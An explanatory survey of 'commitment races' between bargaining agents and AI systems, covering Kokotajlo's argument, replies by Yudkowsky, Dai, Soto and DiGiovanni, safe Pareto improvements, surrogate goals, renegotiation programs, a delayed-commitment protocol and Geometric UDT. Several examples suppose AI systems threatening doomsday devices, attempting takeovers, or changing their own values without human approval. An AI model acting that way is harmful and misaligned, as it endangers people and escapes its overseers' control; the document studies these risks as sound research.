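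Suppose that Ann and Ben are consequentialists with $10 to divide, and that each would take $5 if neither could learn the other's plans. If Ben knows that Ann will learn what he has committed to and respond as well as she can, he commits to taking $9, and she accepts $1. Her response is sensible, but she loses $4 because Ben anticipated that she would learn and adapt. If he had committed to $9 without regard to her, learning of it would only have helped her, because she could then take $1 instead of getting nothing.

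Ann can protect herself by committing before she learns about Ben. But thinking about him is a way of learning about him, so she has a reason to commit before she has thought much. A simple table shows how strong that reason can be. In it, committing now means insisting on $9, and an agent who keeps thinking finds out about any commitment the other has made and adapts to it.

| | Ben commits now | Ben keeps thinking |
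| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann commits now | 0, 0 | 9, 1 |
| Ann keeps thinking | 1, 9 | 5, 5 |

If Ann assigns probability q to Ben still thinking, she expects 9q from committing and 4q + 1 from continuing to think. Committing is better when q is above 1/5. If Ann and Ben each assign probability 1/2 to the other still thinking, both commit and get nothing.

The table leaves out what agents might learn by thinking longer, such as which commitments are foolish. Kokotajlo expects them to weigh the value of learning more against the danger of committing too late. He claims that the race makes them commit sooner than would be best for all of them, when they are less wise than they could have been.

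The commitments don't have to be greedy either. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves so that they will resist and severely punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash solution gives, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its standard. Many years later they meet, and neither can back down from all-out war. The difference between the standards may be small. When Ann and Ben had $100 to divide in an earlier example, the Nash solution gave Ann $66.67 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gave her $61.80, a difference of $4.87. They would have gone to war over that difference if each had committed to fighting for the standard that favored them.

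People seldom get into such trouble, partly because they find it hard to make binding commitments. Kokotajlo has a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks what would have happened if she had been able to make any threat credible. An AI system might be able to make its threats credible by changing its own code. He also worries about agents that decide to become updateless, which is like making many commitments at once, all based on whatever the agent believes at the time. He once resolved to become updateless and is now glad that he couldn't really do it.

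### Who counts as first

In ordinary bargaining, committing first usually means committing earlier in time. But when agents predict each other, a commitment can have an effect before anyone makes it. Suppose Ann decides on Monday and Ben decides on Friday. If Ann works out on Monday that Ben will insist on $9 whatever she does, she gives in to a commitment he hasn't made yet. Ben has in effect committed first, because Ann's choice depends on his and not the other way round.

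*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* argues that who knows what often matters more than the order of events. Game theorists call two choices simultaneous if each party chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if they choose on different days. When each party submits a program that can read the other's code, each choice may depend on the other, so neither comes first and the dependence forms a loop.

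The steps of reasoning behind a decision have their own order, separate from the order of events in time. Suppose Ben predicts Ann by simulating the first hundred steps of her thinking. If she realizes at step 101 that her commitment was a mistake, his simulation will miss it, and he will already have responded to the commitment. An agent who thinks very little is easy to predict, so others may adapt to it while it takes no account of them. In the extreme case, it behaves like a rock with a demand painted on it. This suggests that agents should race to think as little as possible, but a participant in a 2009 discussion pointed out a limit to this. If an agent's opponents reason as it does, its decision to think less makes them more likely to think less too.

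One commenter on Kokotajlo's post thinks agents can avoid the race by not looking at each other. In a game of chicken, a driver who puts on a blindfold gives his opponent no reason to throw away the steering wheel. Similarly, agents who can communicate only by simulating each other can decline to do so. Kokotajlo replies that the other agent can still observe the one who isn't looking. Wearing a blindfold is then a kind of commitment to act on one's prior beliefs, made in the hope that the other driver will notice and give way. If both drivers do this and each expects the other to swerve, they crash.

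### Whether sane agents give in

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that such races happen only among agents who respond foolishly to anyone who seems committed. His own policy of graded refusal does not depend on when the other side committed. He is also suspicious of the conclusion that whoever moves first gets $9, especially if the agent who thinks less would win as a result. He developed his decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly sane agents who knew all about each other would have to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and he recommends the same doubt here.

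His policy shows that a capable agent doesn't have to reward early commitments. But it prevents them only if the other side foresees the refusal and adjusts to it. Parfit illustrated this in 1984 with two people on a desert island. One has a bomb and has become someone who always carries out his threats, so he can force the other to work for him. The other escapes by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats. One day the bomb's owner forgets this and threatens to set it off unless he is given a coconut. The other refuses, and both die. Parfit concluded that it had been rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats but was irrational to act on it in that case.

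Kokotajlo agrees that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle commitment races well, but he worries that people will build other kinds of agents. Standard accounts of rationality in decision theory and game theory describe consequentialists in his sense, and an AI system might follow one of these accounts because its designers chose it or because it worked well early on. By the time the system could adopt a better one, it might already be in a commitment race.

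Dai doubts there is a good solution even in theory. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he says others got stuck in about the same place. Yudkowsky has described what he would do in one game, but Dai doesn't know how to turn this into a general decision theory. He suggests that agents may only be able to try to win the races as cleverly as possible, with some trading and cooperation mixed in. Yudkowsky answered that he can't resolve the underlying problem either, and that he had only described properties a solution should have.

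The two skeptics disagree about how bad the results would be. Dai notes that people are poor at resisting threats. Many believers obey out of fear of hell, governments negotiate with terrorists, and film heroes often give in to threats. AI systems that learn from people or defer to them could be just as easy to exploit. Kokotajlo answers that most people would pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. He expects AI systems to build a society that handles these problems at least as well as human society does. Dai finds this comparison too comforting, because today's exploiters have to keep their victims alive and working, while a superintelligent one could demand that its victims build an AI that serves it and then hand over control.

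Both cases rest on guesses about which agents will exist. Kokotajlo gives one general reason for optimism. The more agents refuse to give in, the less anyone gains by making harsh demands, and evolution and culture have given people many habits that protect them from exploitation.

### What an updateless agent should learn

In 2024 Martín Soto, who had studied the question with Demski, argued that updateless choice only moves the problem of hurried commitment. An updateless agent does whatever it would have been good to commit to, so it gets the benefits of early commitment without having to commit early. It still has to decide, though, which facts its later actions may depend on. If they depend on more facts, the agent can respond better to the world, but others also have more ways to manipulate it.

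Soto illustrates the trade-off with a counterfactual mugging in which the trillionth digit of pi replaces the coin. Knowing whether the digit is odd or even might be useful elsewhere, such as on a quiz show. But an agent who learns the answer and acts on it gives no more weight to the case in which the answer is different, so it refuses to pay. In the game of Chicken, the corresponding fact is the other driver's plan. A driver who swerves whenever the other goes straight will never crash, but anyone who knows this will go straight.

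Soto argues that others can still exploit an agent that learns everything and then decides which information to use, if that decision depends on everything the agent has learned. If the decision doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, the agent is acting on its prior again.

Yudkowsky responded that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it reacts to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepts this but says it doesn't affect his argument, because the earlier self still has to choose how to react using only its prior. An agent whose prior implies that most others will give in will choose to be aggressive. If two such agents meet, they fight, even though each has done what was best by its own prior. This is the problem in the table above, where the decision to commit depended on q.

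Another suggestion in the same discussion is to be updateless about observations but not about calculations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto replies that this works if everyone else does it too, but that some agents may see an advantage in ignoring the results of certain calculations, and nothing guarantees that they will all give up that advantage.

Higher intelligence doesn't clearly help agents avoid commitment races. As a Go program improves, it beats humans more easily but not copies of itself. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing against a copy, since agents who find better ways to coordinate may also find better ways to trick each other. He put the chance that most superintelligences easily avoid commitment races at less than one half, and was similarly doubtful that they would all step behind roughly the same veil of ignorance to trade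 with one another.

These are judgments rather than results. Soto himself points out that most thinking about other agents may be safe, and that superintelligences may notice this before they commit to anything. Agents who stake everything on their priors might also die out, just as gamblers who keep betting all their money eventually go broke, even at favorable odds. But agents who always adapt might lose their resources to those who don't, so it isn't clear which kind would survive.

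Soto and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether fairness can end the contest. Yudkowsky's refusals give others a reason to accept his standard of $5. Soto answers that the other side can do the same at a higher level, by finding out which standard Yudkowsky uses and punishing him for any difference from its own. Yudkowsky denies that smart agents would play a game in which whoever reasons at the higher level gets $9. He says that if he met someone who did, he would refuse, and they would suffer for it. Soto points out that Yudkowsky would lose money too. He adds that never rewarding such maneuvers is itself a standard of fairness, which other agents may not share.

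### Incompatible demands from capable agents

DiGiovanni argued in 2023 that even agents who make no mistakes can end up in conflict. He says that ex ante, an agent with unusual values or beliefs may find the risk of a fight worth taking for the chance that the other side gives in. It may also be unable to tell whether the other side is bluffing about its strength. People often expect very intelligent agents to find a deal because some deal is better for both sides than a fight, but he answers that this is true only ex post.

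In his view, much of the optimism comes from treating every conflict as a Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agents agree on which outcome would be better and can reach it through a conditional commitment. In Chicken and the ultimatum game, each side prefers a different efficient outcome, and greater ability doesn't obviously bring them closer to agreement.

He grants that updateless choice may prevent careless commitments. If an agent insisted on the Nash solution only because it had never heard of any other, it could correct this later without losing bargaining power. But each of two updateless agents may deliberately ignore the other's demand, because taking it into account would weaken its own position. They are then playing a simultaneous game of Chicken. Each has a reason to go straight if it thinks the other is likely enough to swerve, and their priors may differ.

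This argument would fail if all highly capable agents reasoned about bargaining in the same way and knew it. DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt that they will. Agents may become powerful enough for a serious conflict before they are especially good at bargaining. Two agents with the same ideal of rationality may still describe a problem differently or pay attention to different evidence. The best way to bargain, unlike perhaps the best way to prove a theorem, also depends on whom one meets, so agents who have met different opponents may learn different methods.

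DiGiovanni shows only that agents who choose well by their own standards can still end up in conflict. How often this would happen depends on their priors and values, and the argument includes no estimate of either.

### The claim that superintelligences could easily solve it

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that agents don't have to hurry to commit. According to the post, an agent only has to commit before it simulates the other side and sees what they have committed to, and before its own thinking becomes so elaborate that others lack the computing power to simulate it. Neither deadline is urgent, so the agent can think for as long as it needs and then commit to a share close to half. The post adds that real agents are produced by evolution and other complicated processes, so nobody is likely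 to predict one accurately by accident.

The author also proposed a way to keep small disagreements from becoming disasters. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51 percent of a pie. They divide it equally, and each destroys whatever the other holds beyond 49 percent. Each then destroys a further half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51. If x is the share each ends up with,

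x = 49 − ½(51 − x)

so x is 47. Claims that exceed the pie by 2 points waste 6 points of it. The waste stays at three times the excess for larger claims, so if both claim 60 percent, each is left with 20. The further penalty prevents a free gamble. Without it, an agent could claim 70 percent in the hope that the other would ask for only 30, and lose nothing if it was wrong.

On April 13, a day after publishing the post, the author lowered their confidence to 75 percent. The argument assumes that an agent can decide what to commit to without imagining the other side so accurately that the other side's threats start to influence it. The agent might also have to think about others to know what they would consider fair.

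Three days later, the author announced a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose Ann has committed to half and refuses to yield to larger demands. She could add an exception for agents who irrevocably committed to an ultimatum before they could have known about the exception. She does better by yielding when she meets one of these agents, and the exception gives nobody a reason to make such a commitment, because it covers only agents who didn't know about it. But if everyone reasons this way, agents who commit rashly and in ignorance will win, and the race to commit first starts again. The author withdrew the claim that resisting the other side's influence is easy, and kept only the claim that the penalties would limit the damage when commitments overlap slightly.

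A commenter on the post had offered a different reason for optimism. When Ann refuses a rock's ultimatum, she is responding to whoever decided to become a rock. If most rocks were once greedy bargainers, people will learn to suspect all rocks, and the tactic will stop working. The post's author thought this might be a better account than their own. But Ann's refusal can discourage that decision only if the greedy bargainer foresees it, and a mind much simpler than hers couldn't simulate her. The author tentatively answered that even a complex agent's decisions may come partly from simple algorithms, some of which a simpler mind could imagine.

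## Ways to limit the damage from incompatible commitments

Agents may commit rashly even when they would do better to wait, so some researchers look for ways to make a clash less destructive. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems may each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a disputed resource before either can verify what the other has done, like Schelling's buyer and seller with their letters in the post. Promising to back down if the demands clash is risky, because others can exploit an agent they know will yield.

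### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach leaves the demands alone and changes what happens when they clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. If p is a pair of strategies, one for each party, and f(p) is the same pair after the change, then

U₁(f(p)) ≥ U₁(p) and U₂(f(p)) ≥ U₂(p), for every p

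and for some p at least one party does strictly better. An ordinary Pareto improvement compares two outcomes. Here the comparison has to hold for every pair of strategies, so the parties can accept the change without knowing how their talks would otherwise have ended.

For example, two countries may be about to fight over a territory worth 100 to each. War would cost each of them 50, and both know that the first would win with probability 60 percent. The expected value of war is therefore 10 for the first country and −10 for the second. If they instead held a lottery for the territory with the same odds, the expected values would be 60 and 40.

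Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, developed the idea for people who send delegates to play a game and can't put probabilities on how the delegates will play it. The territorial dispute used earlier to illustrate Chicken shows how this can work. The countries get 0 each if both mobilize and 2 each if both refrain. If only one mobilizes, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. The countries could tell their delegates to mobilize unarmed troops instead of armies. A country that mobilized alone would still get the land, but if both did, they would reach a standoff worth 1.2 to each. The delegates would have to choose as though a clash were still worth 0. If they each mobilized half the time, as in the equilibrium with random choices, each country's expected payoff would rise from 1.5 to 1.8.

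The instruction about how to value a clash is essential. If the delegates acted on a clash's actual value of 1.2, each would do better by mobilizing, whatever the other side did. Both would always mobilize and get 1.2, which is less than they expected with real armies.

The countries don't have to know which equilibrium the delegates will choose, only that the delegates will play the new version of the game as they would have played the old one. But finding such improvements can be hard in large games. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, under certain assumptions about the delegates, the problem is NP-complete, which roughly means that nobody knows a fast general method for solving it.

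### Surrogate goals

An agent can also try to redirect threats so that carrying them out does less harm. It does this by adopting a surrogate goal, a new goal that others can threaten instead of its original ones. A standard example is the goal of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across.

Suppose Ben demands 20 from Ann and threatens to do something that would cost her 100 and him 5. She gives in to such threats 60 percent of the time. She then adopts the surrogate goal and gives in just as often when he threatens to make the sphere, which would cost him 4.

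| | Ben expects | Ann expects, by her original goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original threat | 10 | −52 |
| Threat to make the sphere | 10.4 | −12 |

Ben prefers the new threat because carrying it out is slightly less bad for him. Ann still gives up 20 as often as before, but when she refuses, the only result is that somebody makes a sphere. Ben has no reason to change his demand, and Ann didn't need his agreement to adopt the goal.

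Ann has to take the sphere seriously, because if she gave in to the new threat less than about 58 percent of the time, Ben would do better to go back to the old one. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that she needn't change her goals in general, as long as she responds to both threats the same way. If Ben isn't sure that she will, she may have to make the new threat more attractive to him, for instance by giving in to it slightly more often.

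### Keeping the demands but changing the fight

A renegotiation program keeps an agent's original demand but accepts a less destructive outcome if the demands clash and the other side's program does the same. The agenda's example is a negotiation between two AI systems, A and B, over what values to give a successor. A's original program demands 50 percent of the influence over those values, no matter what. B's program demands 80 percent and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. If A and B both run these programs, the device goes off.

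The two systems can submit renegotiation programs instead. A still demands 50 percent and B still demands 80. If each program detects that the other can renegotiate, both propose that the systems attempt a takeover without any doomsday device, and the systems do so because the proposals match. If only one of the programs can renegotiate, the original demands and threats apply.

Suppose each system's payoff is its percentage share, and the device going off is worth −100 to both, so either would rather get no share than see that happen. If a fight without the device is worth 20 to A and 40 to B on average, renegotiation gains A 120 and B 140 compared with the device going off. They still fight, although an agreed division could have been better for both. In a more ambitious version, they would simulate the war and honor the result.

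The agenda mentions single combat as a historical precedent, along with "counting coup," a practice among Plains Indians in which a warrior won honor by touching an enemy instead of killing him. It says that AI systems are likely to differ from these cases in important ways.

Such programs are attractive because A and B don't have to agree on what is fair. The bargaining solutions of Nash or Kalai and Smorodinsky would require them to settle on a division, and Yudkowsky's refusals require each to have a standard of fairness. With such programs, A can still think it deserves half while B thinks it deserves 80 percent.

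### When each agent prefers to take part

An improvement that benefits both sides ex post may look unattractive ex ante if an agent fears that accepting it would weaken its bargaining position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this problem for agents that submit programs able to read each other's code. Each agent does what is best by its own beliefs, which may be wrong about what the others will do, so the agents can easily make incompatible demands.

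Their basic program works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program can renegotiate. If not, it follows its original strategy.
2. If so, it works out what the two original strategies would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that result, it carries out its part. Otherwise, it accepts the original result.

An agent loses nothing by using this program instead of its original strategy, provided that the other side doesn't punish it merely for being willing to renegotiate. If the two sides' proposals match, renegotiation leaves the agent at least as well off. If they don't match, or the other program can't renegotiate, the result is the same as under the original strategy.

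DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that agents are certain there will be no such punishment. They find such punishment implausible because a program that can renegotiate treats an opponent who won't renegotiate exactly as the original strategy would. They also assume that an agent chooses to renegotiate when its expected payoff is the same either way.

The agents still have to make matching proposals. In the dispute over the territory, one country might accept only a lottery that reflected its chance of winning, while the other insisted on a coin toss. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate it with two AI assistants that are arranging a meeting for their principals. The principals meet only if both assistants choose the same slot:

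| | First principal gets | Second principal gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

If each assistant insists on its principal's favorite slot, there is no meeting. Slots 1, 2 and 3 would all be better for both principals than no meeting, so the assistants could easily propose different improvements.

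To deal with this, the researchers let each program propose a set of outcomes it would accept. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule selects an outcome that is efficient among those in the overlap. Agents needn't dispute the choice of rule, because an agent that dislikes a rule can adjust its set to get the result it would have had under a different one.

The main result concerns a floor for each party, which is the lowest payoff that the party gets in any efficient outcome:

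floorᵢ = the minimum of uᵢ(e) over all efficient outcomes e

In the scheduling example, the floor is 1 for each principal, because each gets 1 when the other gets its favorite slot. Suppose talks fail and the first assistant then adds to its set every feasible outcome that gives its own principal at least 1 and the second principal exactly 1. The second assistant gains nothing by holding out for one of these, since it could have gotten 1 for its principal by accepting slot 1. It would have a reason to hold out if the first assistant also offered outcomes worth 2 to the second principal.

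By the same argument, the second assistant can safely add outcomes that give the first principal exactly 1. The two enlarged sets overlap, and both principals get at least 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under their assumptions, each agent likes a program that allows this kind of renegotiation at least as much as one that doesn't, and if all agents use such programs, none ends up below the floor.

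The sets must be able to depend on the other program, because an outcome that improves on a failed negotiation with one opponent could replace a better deal with another. An agent that had to offer that outcome to everyone might prefer not to offer it at all.

How much protection this gives depends on the game. In Samin's version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver a payoff of −100, and the floor is −1, the payoff from swerving while the other goes straight. With the doomsday device, the floor is 0, because one efficient outcome gives everything to the other side. The theorem therefore rules out the device, but not a fight that leaves both systems with almost nothing.

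No general guarantee can be much stronger than this floor. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents may finish only slightly above it, even if every round of talks makes both of them better off. This can happen when each agent expects the other to concede a little in every round and accept almost any terms in the last one, so each offers as little as it can along the way. Yudkowsky's descending lists give the same floor to agents who all use them, but he didn't prove that each agent has its own reason to use them.

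The theorem also has demanding conditions. Each agent must know everyone's payoffs and be able to verify the others' programs exactly, including what those programs would have done in other circumstances. Clippy had trouble with this kind of verification when it considered Friendly's promise. The agents must also commit independently. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains that an agent must either regard its own commitment as negligible evidence about the others' commitments or ignore such evidence. Acausal bargainers who treat their choices as evidence about each other don't meet this condition, though the organization says that in unpublished work the core of the argument doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous commitment.

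The assumptions about beliefs are more doubtful. An agent has to be certain that the other side won't respond to the extra outcomes by becoming less accommodating. The Center on Long-Term Risk at first called these assumptions mild, but since July 2026 it has called them arguably strong. The researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the program offers its fallback outcome to anyone who renegotiates, however aggressively, so an opponent has little to lose by becoming more aggressive. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that the program needs reworking. It thinks that offering the fallback only to opponents who don't take advantage of it would probably solve the problem, but it hasn't yet confirmed this formally.

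### The temptation to demand more

Even a sound renegotiation program can change what agents initially demand. Suppose B can demand either 50 percent, which A would accept, or 80 percent, which A accepts with probability p. If refusal sets off the device, the higher demand is worth 80p − 100(1 − p) to B, so it is better only if p is above 83 percent. If refusal instead leads to a fight worth 40 to B, the higher demand is worth 80p + 40(1 − p), and p only has to exceed 25 percent.

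If p is 50 percent, B demands 50 without renegotiation and 80 with it. A's payoff falls from 50 to 20, whether it gives in or fights. The definition of a safe Pareto improvement compares each pair of strategies with the changed version of the same pair. Here B has chosen a different strategy, so A's loss doesn't contradict the definition.

A should therefore take part only if doing so doesn't encourage B to demand more. The agenda describes two ways to make this precise. Under participation independence, B makes the same demand it would have made if A hadn't taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, B makes the same demand it would have made if it had known in advance that A wouldn't take part. B could satisfy the first condition but not the second if it expected most agents to renegotiate and so raised its demand from 50 to 60 percent, whichever agent it faced.

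In the 2024 model, participation independence is enough, given the assumptions about beliefs. Some researchers think the second condition also matters. If B raises its demands because it expects conflict to do little damage, B becomes more dangerous to agents who refuse to renegotiate. To meet that condition, developers may have to plan carefully which decisions an AI system makes before it adopts the remedy. The agenda leaves open whether the condition is necessary.

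Oesterheld has raised another difficulty, which the agenda calls the justification gap. An improvement may be safe compared with some default way of playing, such as sending delegates to play the original game, but this does not give an agent a reason to prefer the improved default to its other options. In the territorial dispute, for example, a country might expect to do better by sending a delegate with orders always to mobilize. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by constructing improvements on any program an agent might have used.

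### Decisions that rule the remedy out

Earlier decisions may make safe Pareto improvements impossible by the time a conflict comes. Surrogate goals may be especially sensitive to timing. If Ann adopts her surrogate goal first, she will already care about the sphere when she sets her bargaining policy, so she will have a reason not to provoke threats against it. If she settles her demands first, knowing that others will threaten only the sphere, she can be reckless without risking anything she currently cares about. Others may then refuse to redirect their threats to the sphere.

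Sensible precautions can also prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. Suppose developers forbid the system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't reach anyone to ask.

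The organization expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but isn't confident enough to rely on this. It plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out such improvements. It also warns that training models to avoid these mistakes could backfire, for example by making them delay helpful commitments.

### A delay before commitments bind

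Safe Pareto improvements reduce the damage from a clash. A proposal called the boomerang protocol is meant to prevent the clash by giving agents time to withdraw. In the usual story about Chicken, a driver throws the steering wheel out of the car. Under this protocol, the wheel flies back and the driver has one chance to catch it.

The protocol needs a shared system for recording commitments, such as a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together) or an international body. It has three main rules:

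- Every commitment is tentative for a fixed period, say one minute, and nobody can shorten it.
- Before the period ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and reveals it only afterward.
- The decision may depend on another agent's decision only if the other commitment becomes binding earlier.

Suppose that going straight while the other driver swerves is worth 10, swerving while the other goes straight is worth −20, and a crash is worth −100 to each. One second after the start, Alice commits to going straight. Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. They would crash without the protocol, but under it both learn that Alice committed first, and only Bob can make his decision depend on hers. He submits "withdraw if Alice keeps her commitment." She keeps hers, so he swerves.

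In a single encounter, Bob gains nothing by submitting an unconditional decision to go straight in the hope that Alice will lose her nerve, because she can't see his decision before she makes her own. If she withdraws, he goes straight under either the conditional or the unconditional decision, and if she doesn't, the conditional one saves him from a crash.

The protocol doesn't end the race to commit first, because Alice gets 10 and Bob gets −20. It is meant to confine the race to the opening moments, but if agents could end the tentative period early, they would race to do so. An agent might also submit its sealed decision at once to suggest that it won't withdraw, so others would hurry to do the same. Requiring everyone to wait before submitting a decision could prevent this.

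A hasty first commitment can also leave both drivers worse off than they could have been. Suppose Bob thinks of a better plan, in which both stop, he publicly admits that Alice is braver, and he pays her 1. This would give her 11 and him −1. But Alice can't safely withdraw unless she knows that Bob will carry out the plan, which becomes binding only after her decision is due. An additional rule therefore lets a later committer invite an earlier one to make her decision depend on his.

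This starts a new bargaining game. Alice can reject Bob's plan and wait for a better one, but she may wait so long that he has no time to make another offer. The protocol could set a deadline so that everyone would know which offer was the last, but that turns the last offer into an ultimatum.

The harder problem is getting agents to use the system. An agent that wants to bind itself immediately can do so outside the system unless other agents penalize it, and each of them would rather leave the penalizing to someone else. An agent could also announce its decision and pay a reliable intermediary to seal and submit it, which would make the commitment credible before the period ends. An agent that expects many encounters may refuse to withdraw even when it was second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Making everyone anonymous would prevent this, but it would also destroy the good reputations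 that help people cooperate.

Agents are more likely to accept the protocol before they know who would be quickest or most ruthless without it, like people behind a veil of ignorance. But agents that only reason about each other can't use it, because they have no shared record of who committed first.

### Open-minded updatelessness

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its prior, so a bad prior can bind it to a disastrous demand even if no contract or machine enforces it. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author proposed open-minded updatelessness to reduce this risk. An open-minded agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had overlooked, then follows the policy that looks best from the revised prior. It still doesn't use its observations to rule out possibilities.

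An agent might have considered Omega, who rewards people who would pay $100 if a coin lands tails, but never have thought of No-mega, who rewards people who would refuse. Its best policy is then to pay. If it later thinks of No-mega and judges that it should have given No-mega a 40 percent chance from the beginning, paying has an expected value of $2,970 and refusing $4,000. An open-minded agent switches to refusing, while one bound by its first prior keeps paying.

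This helps when an agent made a demand out of ignorance, but not when two agents have considered all the same possibilities and clash because they weigh them differently. An agent also needs a way to tell an overlooked possibility from ordinary evidence, or others could weaken its commitments by presenting their own demands as something it should have considered.

### Geometric UDT

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns some of these ideas into an explicit rule. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory.) Demski begins with a powerful AI system that is supposed to learn what people value. Its designers have narrowed the possibilities to puppies and rainbows, which they consider equally likely. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The system will know which one people value within three seconds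 of starting.

No difficulty arises if each hypothesis about human values concerns only the world in which it is true. Always making puppies is worth 45 in expectation, always making rainbows is worth 50, and making whichever people value is worth 95. Judged from the prior, the best policy is therefore to learn which one people value and make it.

But people may also care about what happens in worlds other than their own. Demski calls hypotheses that allow for this "nosy neighbors." Suppose that if people value puppies, they value puppies in the rainbow world just as much as in their own, and that the same holds for rainbows. The values are now:

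| Policy | If people value puppies | If people value rainbows | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Make what people in each world value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

An updateless system that maximizes expected value makes rainbows everywhere, even after learning for certain that people value puppies, so people get nothing they want.

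Demski proposes choosing a policy as though the hypotheses were parties to a bargain. The disagreement point is the policy π₀ of an agent that updates on what it learns in the ordinary way. The system then applies the Nash bargaining solution and chooses the policy π that maximizes the product of the gains:

Πₕ [Eₕ(π) − Eₕ(π₀)]

Here Eₕ(π) is the expected value of policy π if hypothesis h is correct, and the product runs over all the hypotheses. Demski also suggests a version that weights each hypothesis by its probability. As a commenter noticed, the rule has to exclude policies worse than π₀ under some hypothesis, since the product of two losses is also positive.

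In the example, π₀ makes what people in each world value. Always making rainbows would change the two values by −90 and +100, so the rule excludes it. There are no gains to share between the hypotheses. The system does no better than π₀, but π₀ is at least acceptable whichever hypothesis is true.

Gains appear if the worlds differ in what they can produce. Suppose puppies are twice as easy to make in the rainbow world, and rainbows are twice as easy to make in the puppy world. Then π₀ is still worth 90 and 100, but making each thing where it is easier is worth 180 and 200. The gains over π₀ are 90 and 100, and no other policy has a larger product of gains.

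Because the chosen policy is Pareto efficient, it also maximizes expected value under some prior, though perhaps not the designers' own. In the original example, a prior of about 52.6 percent for puppies makes all four policies equally good, so π₀ is among the best. Demski describes the change as replacing an honest prior with a fair one.

### Objections to Geometric UDT

A commenter on the post thinks always making rainbows is right, because if people care equally about all worlds, it makes no difference which one they are in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agrees if the even odds mean that people want some of each. But if people have one true set of values and the odds reflect ignorance of what those values are, Demski would rather have a guarantee under those values than the highest average.

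Geometric UDT is guaranteed only to do no worse than π₀, the policy of learning and adapting. If people do value rainbows, always making them is worth 200, while Geometric UDT provides 100. So a person who doesn't know her own values can't say that the rule will serve them better than ordinary updateless choice whatever they turn out to be, but she can use it to avoid getting nothing.

The rule's effect also depends on what counts as a separate hypothesis. Suppose Ann must choose a policy for dividing $10 with Ben. Ben may be responsive, offering $5 if he predicts that she would refuse $1, or he may have committed to offering $1 whatever she does. If she updates in the ordinary way, she always accepts $1. Compared with that, a policy of refusing $1 would gain her $4 if Ben is responsive and lose her $1 if he is committed. If she treats these as two hypotheses, the rule forbids her to refuse.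 If she treats them as one uncertain situation, she refuses whenever the probability that Ben is responsive is above 20 percent. The rule can therefore keep her from fighting a committed opponent but also stop her from deterring a low offer from a responsive one.

Demski identifies a further failure, which occurs when two hypotheses have exactly opposed values. Any change that is better under one is worse under the other, so the only permitted changes leave both where they were. Both gains are then 0, which makes the whole product 0 however much the other hypotheses would gain. If a third hypothesis could gain 50 without affecting the other two, the product would be 0 × 0 × 50 = 0, the same as for π₀, so the rule ranks the improvement and doing nothing equally. Another commenter noted that a single conflicting pair is enough to cause this.

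The problem is worse if the set of hypotheses is so broad that each has an exact opposite, which Demski expects to be common with machine learning. In that case, no Pareto improvements exist, and the system simply updates as it learns. Demski suggests requiring efficiency only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that almost certainly includes the correct one, but doesn't yet have a rule for choosing the coalition.
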